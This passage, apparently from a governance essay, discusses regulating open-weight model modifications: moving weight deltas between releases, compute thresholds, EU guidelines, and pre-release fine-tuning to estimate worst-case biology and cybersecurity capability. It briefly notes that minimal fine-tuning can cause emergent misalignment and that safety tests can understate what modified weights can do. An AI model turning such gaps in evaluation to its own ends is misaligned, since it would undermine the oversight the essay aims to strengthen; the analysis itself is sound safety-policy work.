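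In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg object to relying on compute because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, an unexpected and broad change for the worse in a model's behaviour. They propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification adds or increases a risk. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) repeat the criticism in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, citing methods that edit stored facts or steer a model's internal activity with negligible compute. Moving deltas from one base model to another is also a way to modify a model with negligible compute.

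A risk assessment would look at what the delta does, which matters more than what it took to produce. But Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that such testing is a heavy burden for small organisations. If the delta is public and many people add it to the same release, it would make more sense for one body to test the combination once.

### What recent releases changed

In 2026 developers have published both refreshes and generation changes.

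| Release | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (31 July 2026) | Post-training; same architecture and size as the April preview | Refresh |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Post-training; built on GLM-5.2's base | Refresh |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (2026) | Further training of Qwen3 bases on 784 million tokens | Continued pretraining |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (September 2024) | A separate pretraining run from Qwen2-1.5B, by Sweeney's account | Fresh pretraining run |
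| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Size rose from 284 to 552 billion weights | Generation change |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Different layers, attention and vocabulary from Qwen3 | Generation change |

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) is the source for the two refreshes and for the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Calling that model a generation change is an inference from its size, since a model can't nearly double its number of weights while keeping all its matrices the same.

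Tao and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how closely related some of these versions are. They gave each updated model its predecessor's KV cache, which holds the intermediate results for text the predecessor had already processed, and asked the updated model to find values in a long list of records. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32,000 tokens of text.

| Update | With its own cache | With its predecessor's cache |
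|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2 | 13.0 |

They consider the results consistent with partly shared internal coordinates, which transferring a delta also depends on. Reading an old cache is a different operation from adding a delta, so the results don't show that deltas would transfer between the same versions. Still, even a refresh of the same model can be a poor match. The weak result for Qwen3 fits the loss that Chen and colleagues measured when they moved an adapter to the 2507 release of a smaller Qwen3 model.

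The refreshes also make it unclear what counts as a new model. If GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, a regulator who tests base models has nothing new to test, and adding GLM-5.2's delta to that base just reproduces GLM-5.2. The EU guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of one model's lifecycle, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 would probably count as the same model as its preview. Yet *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the 0731 release solved 82.7% of the agentic tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 61.8% for the preview.

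That 21-point gain took about three months and did not change the model's architecture or size. A test of the April preview would have been out of date by August even if nobody outside DeepSeek had changed the weights. A certificate for tool-like models is also less relevant than it might seem, because the main product in these releases is already an agent. The certificate could apply only to the pretrained base model, if the developer publishes one.

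### Testing a release with known deltas added

A tester could add the best public deltas from earlier releases to each new candidate and run the agentic tests on the results. Adding the deltas takes almost no compute, so nearly all the expense would come from running the tests. Hacker and Holweg recommend testing base and modified models together and keeping a database of modifications, which could supply the list of deltas. Nobody appears to have made testing with earlier deltas a standard part of releasing a model.

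The EU guidelines offer some support for placing this duty on the developer. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change systemic risk. One can infer that providers of models with systemic risk should foresee at least some smaller modifications, and a popular delta for the previous release is an obvious candidate. This wouldn't apply to DeepSeek-V4-Flash if the estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations is right, unless the Commission designated the model separately.

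A good score with an old delta is strong evidence that the release can become an agent, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it is safe. In the OLMo 2 experiments, some deltas that initially ruined a model's score led to better results after fine-tuning. Rounding can also erase a small delta in a compressed release, and a wrong output format can hide a skill the model still has. A tester would need to try several delta strengths and a short round of repair training before drawing conclusions from a failure.

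The list of deltas will also be incomplete. Companies keep some private, and others appear only after the release, as Tülu 3 did after Llama 3. The regulator could retest old releases whenever an important delta appears, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

After a generation change, old weight differences mostly don't fit the new base model, so the test has little to measure. Developers can still transfer skills by training the new model on the old model's text or output probabilities, but a tester who tried only weight addition would miss that.

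### Fine-tuning before release

OpenAI used a more demanding test before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking competitions. The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to publish.

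This test doesn't need a suitable delta, and it works equally well on a new generation of base model. It also measures what a determined user could achieve with further training, which adding a delta once can't measure.

The result is a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone with better methods might get more out of the same weights. It is therefore not a worst case, though it is often described as one. DeepSeek's 21-point gain shows how much post-training can improve in a few months. A developer that had pushed its model as far as it could in April might have reported a maximum that its own staff exceeded in July.

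The other objection is cost. OpenAI had the chips, training environments and staff, while a regulator or small developer may have none of these. Testing with known deltas would therefore be a sensible first step. If adding an old delta to the new release produces a capable agent, the tester has an answer without any training and can reserve expensive fine-tuning for releases where the addition fails.

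A certificate for an AI model could list the modifications that the tester tried, so that nobody assumes it covers others. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers specify planned changes to a medical device's model in advance, as Afdideh and colleagues describe. But audits found that these submissions often omit the technical details needed to judge a change.

### Publishing only post-trained weights

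A developer can also withhold the pretrained base and publish only the finished model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The regulator then tests a version closer to what most people will run. Outsiders can't compute the weight difference from that release's post-training, so they would find it harder to move its skills to another model.

This doesn't prevent anyone from adding an older delta to the new model. Post-trained models can receive deltas too, though the results in Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala were mixed. This also doesn't affect base models that are already public.

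Withholding a base model would hurt people with legitimate uses for it. The Basque and Estonian projects, for example, could use Meta's chat vector only because Meta had published both the base and chat versions of Llama. With only the chat version, they would have had to train it directly on their languages. When Huang and colleagues tried that in Chinese, it worked less well than using the chat vector.

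Withholding the base model could even be counterproductive for a regulator who wants to keep agents out of circulation. The finished model usually includes the developer's own agentic training, so users would get a working agent without adding anything.
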